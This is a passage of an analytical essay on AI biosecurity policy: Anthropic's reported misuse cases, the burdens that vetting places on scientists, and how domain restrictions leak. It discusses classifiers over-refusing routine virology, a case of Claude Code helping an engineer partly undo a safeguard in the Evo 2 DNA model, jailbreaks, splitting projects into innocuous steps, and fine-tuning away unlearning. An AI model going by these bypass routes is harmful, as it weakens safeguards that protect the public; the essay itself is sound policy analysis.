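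In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and the statistical plan, for a state-associated laboratory that planned to work with live orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox and mpox. The project aimed to identify genes that suppress an immune defence and to confirm that removing one makes the virus milder in mice. The classifier allowed the request because the project focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic was concerned that the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the genes' function. The account also looked suspicious because more than a dozen unrelated customers were sharing it.

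The fourth researcher built an atlas of venom toxins and software to optimise them, with the explicit goal of finding painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. Some of the molecules in the atlas act on targets linked to paralysis, and export controls cover the underlying toxins. Anthropic also noted that the research was part of a state-supported programme, and that international compliance assessments had raised concerns about this class of toxins in that location.

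The fifth researcher used Claude to redesign several toxins by computer for a national research programme, again with mostly medical aims. The work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus. Notably, the researcher told Claude to describe these vaguely in quarterly progress reports.

In the last two cases the classifier let most of the work through, as designed, because it was meant to keep novices away from known weapons and both researchers were skilled and studying new compounds. Anthropic banned them in May for breaking its rules on supported regions, so it never had to decide what the toxins were for.

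### Basic biology or a weapons programme

Several scientists thought that Anthropic had made ordinary research look sinister. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many if not all of the experiments were essentially basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek report on the dispute. Researchers often study naturally occurring mutations in a suitable virus or in a pseudovirus, a laboratory stand-in for the real one. This can show how a virus causes disease and how to treat it. Andersen also complained that Claude may block routine questions, such as comparing the genomes of two Ebola strains.

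Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who similarly argued that the chosen pathogens are current public health threats in different parts of the world, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own". He thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. A second expert, who asked not to be named, found the cases compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the same help that American and European scientists already have.

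Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, took the opposite view. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. This goes well beyond what Anthropic claimed. Weber may know details that the company left out of the public version, but the published facts don't establish that any of the five was developing a weapon.

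Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who has advised Anthropic but did not work on the report, took a position between these two. According to Dnews, she wants companies to keep publishing real cases but warns that people may be overestimating how much today's models could help someone misuse biology.

The orthopoxvirus case shows how easily a description can change a project's apparent purpose. Gounder summarises the project as altering the viruses to better evade immune defences. Dnews describes it as a search for mutations that would make the virus less virulent in mice. Anthropic's account better supports the Dnews version, though the company calls the document an "immune-evasion" application in its introduction. A reviewer who read only one of these summaries could easily misjudge the project's purpose.

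Andersen is probably right that much of the work was basic biology, but most Biopreparat scientists would have said the same about their own work, many of them sincerely. A developer can learn from that label what kind of knowledge a project produces, but the danger depends on who uses the knowledge later.

For some experiments, the developer may not need to know the purpose. If the avian influenza plan was as Anthropic describes, success would have produced a virus better able to spread between mammals, which could be released by an accident in an honest laboratory as well as by an attacker. The American policy of July 2026 judges research by its likely outcome, whatever the scientist intends. A developer that did the same could refuse to help with such a project anywhere in the world without accusing anybody. Whether refusal was justified for the influenza plan depends on details that Anthropic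 withheld, such as how much of the work the researcher could have done with a harmless substitute.

The venom atlas is different because venom doesn't spread from person to person, so an accident with it could not start an epidemic. The same computer files could lead to a painkiller or a paralysing agent, so purpose matters a great deal, but the content of the requests doesn't reveal it. Anthropic drew the same conclusion from the toxin cases, writing that a classifier can't enable the benefit and prevent the harm at the same time. It thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, where access depends on facts about the person.

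### When concealment counts as evidence

Concealment is evidence of bad intent only if people with bad intent conceal more often than innocent people in the same position. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 scientists who use Claude for pathogen research from a blocked country works for a weapons programme. All of them have to hide their location to use Claude, so discovering that one has done so doesn't change the 1 in 1,000 chance that this scientist works for a weapons programme.

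Hiding the subject of the research is more informative. Suppose that half of weapons scientists disguise the name of the agent in their reports, but only 1 in 20 of the others does. A disguised name then raises the probability that the person is a weapons scientist to about 1%. That would justify asking questions before giving more help, but it would still be wrong to call the person a weapons scientist, since about 99 of every 100 people who disguised the name would be innocent.

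The proportions are unknown. A scientist might be vague to protect an unpublished result or a patent. In the toxin case, the vague descriptions also appeared in progress reports, so the researcher was presumably hiding the details from whoever read those reports, not from Anthropic. Koblentz told Gounder that someone could be getting around access controls to keep work secret, which can indicate a weapons programme, or just to use the best tools for their research and career.

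Hiding a location is more suspicious when the user had no need to do it. If a university in a supported country applies for access and its requests then arrive through a disguised connection from somewhere else, the developer has good reason to suspend the account and phone the university, since the simplest explanation might be a stolen password.

### Affiliation and country

A military affiliation does not by itself indicate a weapons programme, because many armies pay for medical research. Koblentz points out that the American military conducts and sponsors work on infectious diseases that could affect its troops. Gounder adds that a new agreement on biodefence and pandemic preparedness could give the Pentagon as much as $2 billion that now belongs to the National Institutes of Health. If military money were evidence of a weapons programme, this change in the federal budget would make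 a good deal of American vaccine research suspect.

It matters more whether the affiliation fits the rest of the application. A military hospital has an obvious reason to study a fever common among its soldiers. The chikungunya application was more troubling because it presented civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. Even then, the mismatch is a reason to ask for an explanation, which someone who applies openly can give. Anthropic can hardly contact a person using Claude covertly to ask for one, and that person couldn't provide it.

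Koblentz told Gounder that he would want to see the researcher's publications and interests, the institution's links, the funding, and evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. A developer with a proper application could examine most of these. Anthropic withheld the names from its September report for fear of exposing the scientists to harm, which was decent but means that readers can't check the company's suspicions.

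A user's country is fair evidence of whether a weapons programme might exist for a scientist to serve, but poor evidence about the individual. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of which it judged to be ordinary civilian science. Those users presumably also had the state institution, blocked country and hidden location that made the five cases look suspicious. If so, Anthropic's findings imply that someone with all three features was still more likely than not to be doing ordinary work.

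A developer may have other reasons to exclude a country. It may have to comply with export rules, or it may not want to strengthen a rival state's science in general. It also can't easily verify documents from an institution that answers to a hostile government. These reasons don't require a judgement about anyone's intentions. A developer that relies on them should say so, because a ban for being in the wrong country is much less damaging to a scientist than a ban for suspected weapons work.

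A rule about countries also leaves the original problem unsolved in the countries it permits. If the researcher with the venom atlas had worked at a university in France, no regional rule would have applied, and the same classifier would have let the same work through. Anthropic could defend treating the two researchers differently by citing assessors' suspicions about the first researcher's government. But the French university might also have a dishonest employee, and to find that person Anthropic would have to look at the project and how its requests changed over time.

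## What vetting costs legitimate scientists

Even if a developer approved every honest scientist who applied for a restricted model and rejected every dishonest one, the honest scientists would still have to prove who they are, wait for an answer and accept conditions that other users don't face. A better classifier would wrongly block fewer requests, but it wouldn't make the application process any shorter.

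### What an honest applicant gives up

OpenAI can ask applicants for documents beyond the form, both before it approves biology access to its general models and at any time afterwards. The person who signs must confirm "after due inquiry" that the application is accurate and complete, and that they have all the internal approvals they need. For a university scientist, this could mean weeks of emails with a legal office before they can apply.

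Scientists also have to wait for access. Anthropic blocked professional biology on Fable 5 from its launch in June 2026, and in September it still expected to open enrolment for scientists "soon". Except for the first few participants, even virologists with perfect credentials spent those three months on an older model.

Applicants also have to describe their research before they do it. OpenAI permits only the uses in the approved application, so a scientist who wants clear permission has to explain an unpublished idea in some detail. Research also changes direction, and under OpenAI's terms, a customer that doesn't report a change to its application breaches both the access terms and its main agreement with the company. A laboratory that forgets to report work on a new virus could put its university's other OpenAI services at risk. OpenAI may never enforce this, but the university's lawyers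 have to plan for the possibility.

Prompts and answers for Mythos and Fable models are stored for 30 days. This is awkward for scientists who have promised a hospital or commercial partner not to leave copies of its data anywhere. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic admitted the policy would be unpopular with customers used to having nothing stored.

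Renewal adds to the work each year. According to press accounts, Anthropic's high-risk grants cover one project and last six months, so a laboratory with three such projects would file six renewals a year. The paperwork favours projects that are already well defined. A scientist is unlikely to fill in a form to pursue a hunch that will probably come to nothing, and nobody will count the lost idea among the harms of vetting.

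Finally, the customer takes on liability for its whole team. If anyone uses the customer's access credentials in a way that breaks the terms, OpenAI's indemnity makes the customer liable, including for the other side's costs and lawyers' fees. The customer would have to pay even if the person responsible were a visiting student who had borrowed a password.

### Who bears the burden

Much of the work in an application takes about as long for five users as for five hundred. Suppose an application takes 60 hours of staff time, including legal review. That is 12 minutes per user for a drug company with 300 users, but 12 hours per user for a laboratory with five.

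A large drug company can also give the work to its existing compliance staff. Its main burden is disclosure, since its list of drug targets may be worth far more than the time it spends on forms. A university laboratory usually has less to lose commercially, but its members change every year, and someone has to open or close an account each time a member joins or leaves.

Vetting is especially hard on start-ups. OpenAI expects customers to separate the duties of people in privileged roles, which is difficult in a company of four where the founder both uses the model and oversees its use. OpenAI can also suspend a customer's access without a refund. A drug company could move its scientists to another project while it disputed the suspension, but a start-up that depends on a single unpublished idea might run out of money before the dispute was settled.

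Students can't sign for their institution, so they need a supervisor who is willing to apply. They also have little time, and a two-month wait for approval would take up a third of a six-month project.

Independent researchers may be unable to get access. OpenAI asks for a verifiable affiliation and a purpose that fits the institution's mission, and retired virologists and scientists between jobs have neither. Their publications may be better evidence of honest intent than a new employee's affiliation, but the form doesn't accommodate applicants without an organisation.

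A scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude can't apply for vetting. Her exclusion may be correct under the company's rules and still have nothing to do with her conduct. It can also harm people elsewhere. For example, a Chinese virologist who monitors bird flu on local farms might be the first to see a dangerous new strain. Scientists in supported countries outside the United States had a milder version of this problem, because Anthropic at first admitted only American organisations.

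### Evidence from the select-agent rules

American scientists have faced much stricter vetting for over twenty years. The select-agent rules govern who may possess, use and transfer pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. Congress strengthened them in 2002, after the anthrax letters. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* notes that government agencies then added stricter programmes of their own, including a security directive from the Department of Defense. Cautious universities could similarly add an internal review to the AI developer's.

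Dias and colleagues tried to measure how much the rules burdened research. According to *Pathogen Security*, a review of the subject, they counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002 for two organisms under the rules and for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover.

| Organism | Under the rules | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, after ÷ before |
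|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select-agent research had become two to five times as expensive, though they acknowledged that their data were uncertain. Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, even though no new rules applied to it. If factors unrelated to the rules raised the cost of anthrax and Ebola research by the same proportion as *Klebsiella* research, the remaining increase would be about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

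Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. *Pathogen Security* objects that the study didn't consider what kind of research the scientists were doing. A vaccine trial in monkeys can cost more than a dozen papers on bacterial genes, so a field that moves from genes to vaccines will publish less per dollar even without the rules.

The rules didn't shrink the field. Both funding and the number of papers per year rose markedly after 2002. Dias and colleagues also found in their 2010 paper that collaboration between organisations had generally grown. But authors entered and left the field faster than in *Klebsiella* research, which may mean that scientists with only a passing interest decided the work wasn't worth the trouble.

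Most of the extra cost probably won't carry over to AI. A laboratory that keeps anthrax needs locks, inventories and inspections, whereas one that uses a restricted model needs a contract and some supervision. The penalties also differ. *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* reports that France backed its pathogen rules with judicial sanctions, and ranks those rules among the most stringent in the world. A scientist who breaks OpenAI's terms might lose access and owe money, but wouldn't be prosecuted for that alone.

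AI vetting could also drive away occasional researchers, perhaps more than the select-agent rules did. Someone who wants to study live anthrax has to accept the rules because the bacterium has no substitute, but a virologist who finds Anthropic's application tiresome can keep using an older model, so she may give up on the application sooner. AI vetting also hasn't come with a surge of public money like the one that kept select-agent research growing.

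In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, the anonymous biologist who protested against Fable 5's restrictions argues that people remember the regulations that lasted and forget the failures, such as the American rules that once treated cryptography as a munition. The select-agent rules are among those that lasted, so other rules may have burdened scientists more for less benefit.

### When the gatekeeper is also a biologist

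A drug company that applies for Mythos has to describe its plans to Anthropic, which is developing drugs itself. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would start preclinical drug programmes, which cover the work before human trials. Reuters later reported that the company had built a wet lab for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic has also bought Coefficient Bio, a biology start-up, reportedly for about $400 million in stock.

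Critics can reasonably say that Anthropic gains from controlling access. Its own scientists can use Mythos models while outside biologists wait for approval, and its staff could learn what others are working on from their applications and conversations. Two people familiar with the company told Reuters that it has a trust problem, because customers with competing drug programmes may worry that Anthropic will learn from their work, even though it walls off their data.

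Anthropic says it works on diseases the industry neglects. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic unveils ‘Claude Science’ for scientific research* (2026) quotes Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, describing these as outside what traditional drug companies "might consider attractive targets". He told Reuters that some experiments go much faster in Anthropic's own laboratory and that the company also wants firsthand experience of biology. Anthropic isn't running clinical trials for now, partly because of concerns about competition. A spokesperson said the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery.

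Anthropic's promise to stay out of clinical trials should reassure drug companies more than universities. Academic and nonprofit laboratories do much of the early research on neglected diseases, the field Anthropic has chosen, so it is likely to compete with them for discoveries, and a doctoral student could still lose the credit for one.

Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes a dispute of this kind. Anthropic announced in September that 950 AI agents had spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for one such enzyme, which Anthropic suspects could be part of a new gene-editing system. Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively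 for his doctoral work at the University of Copenhagen.

Two groups that search DNA data for the same kind of enzyme may well find the same thing, so the match doesn't establish that Anthropic used anything Mestre had typed. But he can't check whether it did. A biologist who has read about his case might well hesitate to describe her best idea on an application form.

Anthropic's conduct doesn't suggest that it restricts biology for profit. It could have sold unrestricted access to rich drug companies from the first day, and it introduced data retention while acknowledging, as Metz reports, "real risks to our business success". But a conflict of interest can affect decisions even without a bad motive. Reviewers who know that an applicant competes with their colleagues may ask for an extra document without quite knowing why. The pressure may also grow because Anthropic has had public shareholders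 to satisfy since its stock market launch in November.

Anthropic could reduce the conflict by keeping applications away from its own biologists and letting an outside auditor confirm that it does so. That would address the fear that ideas would be copied, though its scientists would still get the strongest model first.

### Free seats, credits and private storage

Developers have tried to make their models easier for scientists to use, mostly by cutting prices. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes 10,000 one-year subscriptions that are free, or cost $15 a month for five times the usage. Researchers can also apply for credits of up to $50,000 per project. A separate scheme for rare genetic diseases offers up to $50,000 over six months, according to Clinical Research News' *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *AI for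 Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) named 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners in its credit programme.

Free access helps a laboratory with little money, but it doesn't relieve the burdens of vetting. A climate scientist can use Fable for her work at no cost, while Anthropic still limits researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus models.

The free subscriptions also leave out some of the people who find vetting hardest. The terms of Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) allow only the head of a laboratory at an accredited university or nonprofit institute to apply, for up to 25 seats. For-profit companies don't qualify, so a start-up pays the full price. After a year, the plan renews at the standard price unless the laboratory cancels. Anthropic can also close an account that goes unused for 90 days, and requests that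 Claude declines don't count as use.

Any researcher can apply for credits, with or without an institution. But Anthropic assesses applications for biosecurity, so an independent biologist can pass a check on her project and still have no access to Mythos.

Anthropic has a more direct remedy for data retention. In late November it began to roll out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records in the customer's own cloud. Metz reports that the customer holds the encryption keys. If an automated scan finds signs of a sophisticated attack, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can read the conversation. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including banks, law firms and start-ups. It should suit a drug company well, but it will be less useful to a small laboratory with nobody to run its cloud storage or respond to an alert.

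OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense comes closest to easing both problems because it gives approved teams free use of a less restricted model. But it accepts only defensive projects, and applicants still have to explain their plans and security controls.

Paperwork and delay would be fairly easy to reduce. Anthropic already does a biosecurity assessment for credits, and it could count that assessment towards an application for Mythos. Some of its new partners fund research and presumably read detailed proposals before awarding grants. If Anthropic accepted a funder's review as part of its own, a small laboratory would have to describe its project only once, and an independent researcher with a grant would have an organisation to vouch for her.

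## Under-inclusiveness: hazards that domain restrictions miss

Despite a restriction on biology, someone planning a biological weapon could still get help from an AI model in four ways. The classifier that enforces the restriction might miss a harmful request. The person might need help with something outside the restricted domain. They might split the project into steps that each look ordinary. Or they might use another model that has no such restriction.

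A better classifier would let through fewer harmful requests, and one that could track a whole project would catch some of the requests that people split into parts. But a classifier can't flag a subject that its developer left out of the rules, and Anthropic's classifiers can't screen requests to models that people download from other developers.

### Harmful requests that get through

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that every system the institute had tested by December 2025 was still vulnerable, though harder to exploit than before.

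Developers' own tests suggest that newer classifiers are harder to get past, so this gap can shrink. It can't close completely, because some dangerous requests are identical to those a vaccine researcher would send.

The gap can also widen again. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that over three months in 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became worse at refusing prompts they should refuse, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A single test of a model's safeguards can therefore be out of date within months.

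Refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, the model sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the answer. A test that counted only refusals would have missed these partial answers.

### Hazards outside the listed domains

Anthropic said the stronger safeguards it introduced in May 2025 did not aim to address anything unrelated to CBRN weapons, or to stop jailbreaks that aren't universal, such as one that works on a single question. The company expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to detect and fix them quickly. If the aim is to stop only universal jailbreaks, an attacker who gets one dangerous answer hasn't defeated the safeguards. That standard is reasonable if an amateur would need dozens of answers to build a weapon, but less reasonable if an expert needs only one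 more.

Anthropic has since added cybersecurity and some AI development to its restrictions, but much remains outside them. The freelancers who used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones were working on a weapon, but not one that CBRN classifiers cover. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, adds that a model's resistance to jailbreaks varies a lot between domains.

Only the developer can close this gap, by extending the rule to more domains. But each new domain has harmless users too. Software that coordinates attack drones presumably has much in common with software for surveying crops, so a drone classifier would flag harmless requests from farmers, just as a biology classifier flags harmless requests from virologists.

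Developers also deliberately leave some help inside the domain unrestricted, such as the general insights that OpenAI's models give on dual-use biology. After testing GPT-5.5, SecureBio's virologists and microbiologists thought such insights might still help experienced people choose a research direction. A better classifier wouldn't block these insights unless OpenAI decided that general advice was too dangerous to give.

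### Projects split into ordinary steps

A classifier that assesses one question at a time can mistake a weapons project for doctoral research. Checking an account's whole history could work better, but it would require keeping more of everyone's conversations. It would still fail if someone spread the questions over several accounts or companies, because no single developer would then have enough of them to recognise the project. Detecting such projects depends on developers sharing what they find with each other.

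A step can also look ordinary because it belongs to a different field. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes an experiment with Evo 2, an open-source model of DNA sequences. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Claude Code to modify the model, partly undoing one of its biosecurity safeguards. Most of the work was software engineering, and Claude never refused or asked about its purpose.

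Righetti and colleagues want classifiers to cover dangerous changes to biological models, but they expect that telling harmful coding from legitimate coding will take more work. They ran their experiment in March 2026, before Anthropic blocked most of biology on Fable 5, so the newer classifiers might have stopped some of the work.

### Open-weight models

Improving the safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT does nothing about open-weight models, which people can download, retrain and run without a classifier. It therefore matters how much less capable open-weight models are than those two.

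The best recent measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models concerns cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. SecureBio estimates that closed models lead by around four months in general capability. Neither figure measures the gap in biology, which might be wider or narrower.

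When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on practical virology, the model scored 52%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months in biology too, one with similar knowledge would have appeared roughly between August and November 2026. That model would still trail Mythos 5.2, so it would undermine the narrower safeguards against amateurs more than the wide block aimed at skilled groups.

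Open-weight models also have much weaker safeguards. The best of them refused fewer than half of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, whereas the most cautious closed model refused nearly all. Users can also retrain open-weight models to stop refusing. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI considers open-weight models particularly hard to safeguard and has seen only limited progress in doing so.

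### Biological design tools

Specialised biological tools are harder to compare with Claude or ChatGPT. A protein design tool can't plan a project or explain a failed experiment, but it may design proteins better than a general-purpose model can.

Few of these tools have safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, mostly released since September 2024. Only 3.2% have any documented safeguard, and most of those are frontier language models. Excluding frontier language models, the share is 1.4%, or about 17 models. Roughly two-thirds of the 17 use safety training after the main training, and about a third leave dangerous sequences out of the training data. Only one screens requests or answers while it runs, the method Anthropic and OpenAI depend on most.

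The low percentage is less alarming than it looks, because many of the 1,196 tools are small and probably couldn't contribute much to a weapon. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used language models to extract most of the data from published papers, and it didn't judge how dangerous each tool was or how well its safeguards worked. A count of safeguards among the few most dangerous tools would be more useful. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University made a similar point in December 2025, when she asked Congress to let a federal body define the narrow subset of biological models that pose a risk to society (Pannu, 2025).

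These biological tools used to be hard for novices to operate, which gave some protection. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains how general-purpose models are weakening that protection. An AI agent can suggest the right tool, run it, fix errors and translate the output into plain language. Restricting the agent can keep novices from using these tools only until they have an open-weight agent.

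One response is to restrict the tools themselves. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on how risky a tool is, with checks on who the user is and whether they have a legitimate reason to use it. This resembles the programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for their own models. Managed access can't recall tools that people have already downloaded.

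Restrictions on the tools may also fail against AI agents. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez et al., 2026) found that safeguards built into tools to keep agents out don't work against today's agents. AISI has also tested whether coding agents can rebuild a published tool from limited information. If they can do this reliably, an attacker denied the original will mostly just need some extra time and computing power.

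### Making a model forget

Classifiers and access tiers leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and control who can reach it. The main proposal for open-weight models is to make sure the model lacks that knowledge. A developer can try to remove it after training, which researchers call unlearning, or filter it out of the training data.

For unlearning, the developer collects one set of texts that the model should forget and another that it should retain. The developer then trains the finished model further so that it processes the first set differently and the second set as before. In a method called circuit breaking, this training pushes the model's activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones, which is meant to scramble the information they carried.

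Protections of this kind tend to leave the knowledge in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that people could consistently undo earlier versions with at most a few hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the weights. In their own tests, circuit breaking quickly wore off even when they trained the model on unrelated encyclopedia articles. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

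### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model is harder to corrupt if it never learned the dangerous material. They built and tested their filter in three steps:

1. **Keyword search:** A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to possible threats. Software then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
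2. **Classifier:** A small classifier, trained on 198,184 example documents, read the rest and separated dual-use material from ordinary biology.
3. **Training:** The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data for comparison.

The strongest filter omitted the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Adding the classifier in the final phase lowered the share removed to 4.96%, keeping nearly half of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

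The researchers tested the filtered models with public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering did not appear to lower their scores on subjects outside biology.

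The filtered models were also harder to teach the missing material. The researchers retrained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best earlier protections.

That is a big improvement, but the previous standard was very low. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They think good data would be a bigger obstacle, because their own dataset and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and data on a real weapon would be harder to find. They don't know how much dangerous data an attacker would need.

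The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that wrong facts would be harder to replace than missing ones. It didn't work, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the test, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

### What filtering can't remove

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and models trained on filtered data answered them well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two methods complement each other. But both methods failed, alone and combined, when the researchers retrained the model and also supplied the abstract.

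This matters more now that AI agents can search the web. The researchers point out that anyone whose agent can find a passage could also find it themselves, which limits how much the model adds. But a novice may not understand the passage, and language models are especially good at explaining difficult text.

Filtering also removes the knowledge for every user, whereas a classifier can make exceptions for some, such as virologists. To check whether filtering had harmed other biology knowledge, the researchers used school and college biology questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because those overlapped too much with the material they were trying to remove. The results suggest that the model is still useful to a biology student, but they provide little evidence about a virologist, who would probably find it much less useful.

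O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way around this for companies that keep their weights private. Such a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. The model's ability to use facts missing from its training data, which attackers can exploit, would then let vetted scientists do their work. Stolen weights would also be less useful, because the database would be stored elsewhere.

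It isn't clear how well any of this would work in the most capable models. The experimental models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or troubleshoot. A much stronger model might use the remaining biology to work out some of what the filter removed. This possibility deserves a test because Anthropic's models became good at predicting how a viral shell assembles without explicit training for it.

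### Filtering in biological models

Data filtering looks less effective in models trained on DNA or protein sequences. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such models despite filtering and that people can recover it with common techniques.

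Lukosiute's experiment took one weekend and about $760, whereas an expert had previously needed several weeks. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's contribution, since she could use published code that the expert didn't have. The modified model was clearly better at predicting the viruses in its new training data, but the improvement on other viruses was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). Righetti and colleagues judge the danger low because other public models already do better at such predictions, but they expect the same weakness to matter in future models.

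In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering in open-weight protein models removed the targeted ability and largely spared others, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. The evidence so far supports this for both protein and language models, although filtered language models seem to have withstood fine-tuning for longer, perhaps partly because the sequences left out of a biological model are often in public databases, ready to use, while practical knowledge about weapons is scattered and hard to check.

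### Controls on biological data

If an attacker can restore a missing ability by adding the missing data, it makes sense to protect the data. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) made this case in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February, and more than 100 researchers endorsed the call for controls. The controls would apply to a narrow set of infectious disease data, which scientists would handle much like sensitive health records, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains. Under the proposed tiers, most biological data would stay open, but a scientist who wanted one of the most worrying new datasets would have to prove their identity and get approval for their intended use.

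The cost of building AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shape of proteins, supports the idea of controlling data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training it cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The public database of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. Three graduate students later needed only four months to build an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 2's successor. Because code and computing are so cheap, data is most of what an imitator lacks.

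Righetti and colleagues aren't sure this holds everywhere. Some narrow but dangerous abilities may need very little data, and AI agents could assemble a dataset from facts scattered through the appendices of published papers. Nobody can withdraw data that is already online, so controls would mostly protect future data, such as measurements of how particular changes affect a virus that could cause a pandemic.

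Vaccine developers also want those measurements. A scientist tracking a new outbreak needs data within days, and an approval process designed for weapons risks could easily take longer. Data controls would therefore put the burden of vetting on people who may never use a general-purpose model. However, reviewers at a data repository can judge one dataset and one project at a time, which is easier than judging every question a biologist might ask a chatbot.

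### Whether a leaky restriction is useless

SecureBio concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. This is true of help that both kinds of model can give, but it doesn't follow for help that only the restricted model can give. A restriction can also be worth having because it gains time, makes an attack harder and creates a chance of catching the attacker.

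Restrictions delay attackers only modestly, but the delay recurs with each generation of models. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months and developers restrict every new generation, attackers will always be using models several months behind the newest ones. The delay is most useful if someone uses it, for example, to test what the new model can do and improve the screening of DNA orders before an unrestricted equivalent appears. It matters least if progress slows, because the best open-weight model would then be nearly as good as the restricted one.

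Jailbreaks involve a much shorter delay. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across generations of models. A delay of several hours would matter little to a group whose project lasts months. But AISI's testers are specialists, and an amateur might take far longer or give up.

Cost works similarly. Having to spend $760 and a weekend on a biological model wouldn't deter anyone serious. Needing $200,000 and months of expert time for a dataset would deter most individuals but hardly any governments. Imperfect safeguards are therefore much better at stopping people with few resources than well-resourced groups.

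How much leakage is tolerable also depends on how much benefit the restriction takes from legitimate users. In the earlier invented example, suppose that the expected harm is 30 units when no other model can provide the same help. If an open-weight model is then released that can provide 70% of that help, even a perfect block prevents only 9 units of harm. That still justifies a narrow block that removes 3 units of benefit, but not a wide one that removes 30. As open-weight models improve, the case for blocking a whole field weakens sooner than the case for blocking only its most dangerous part.

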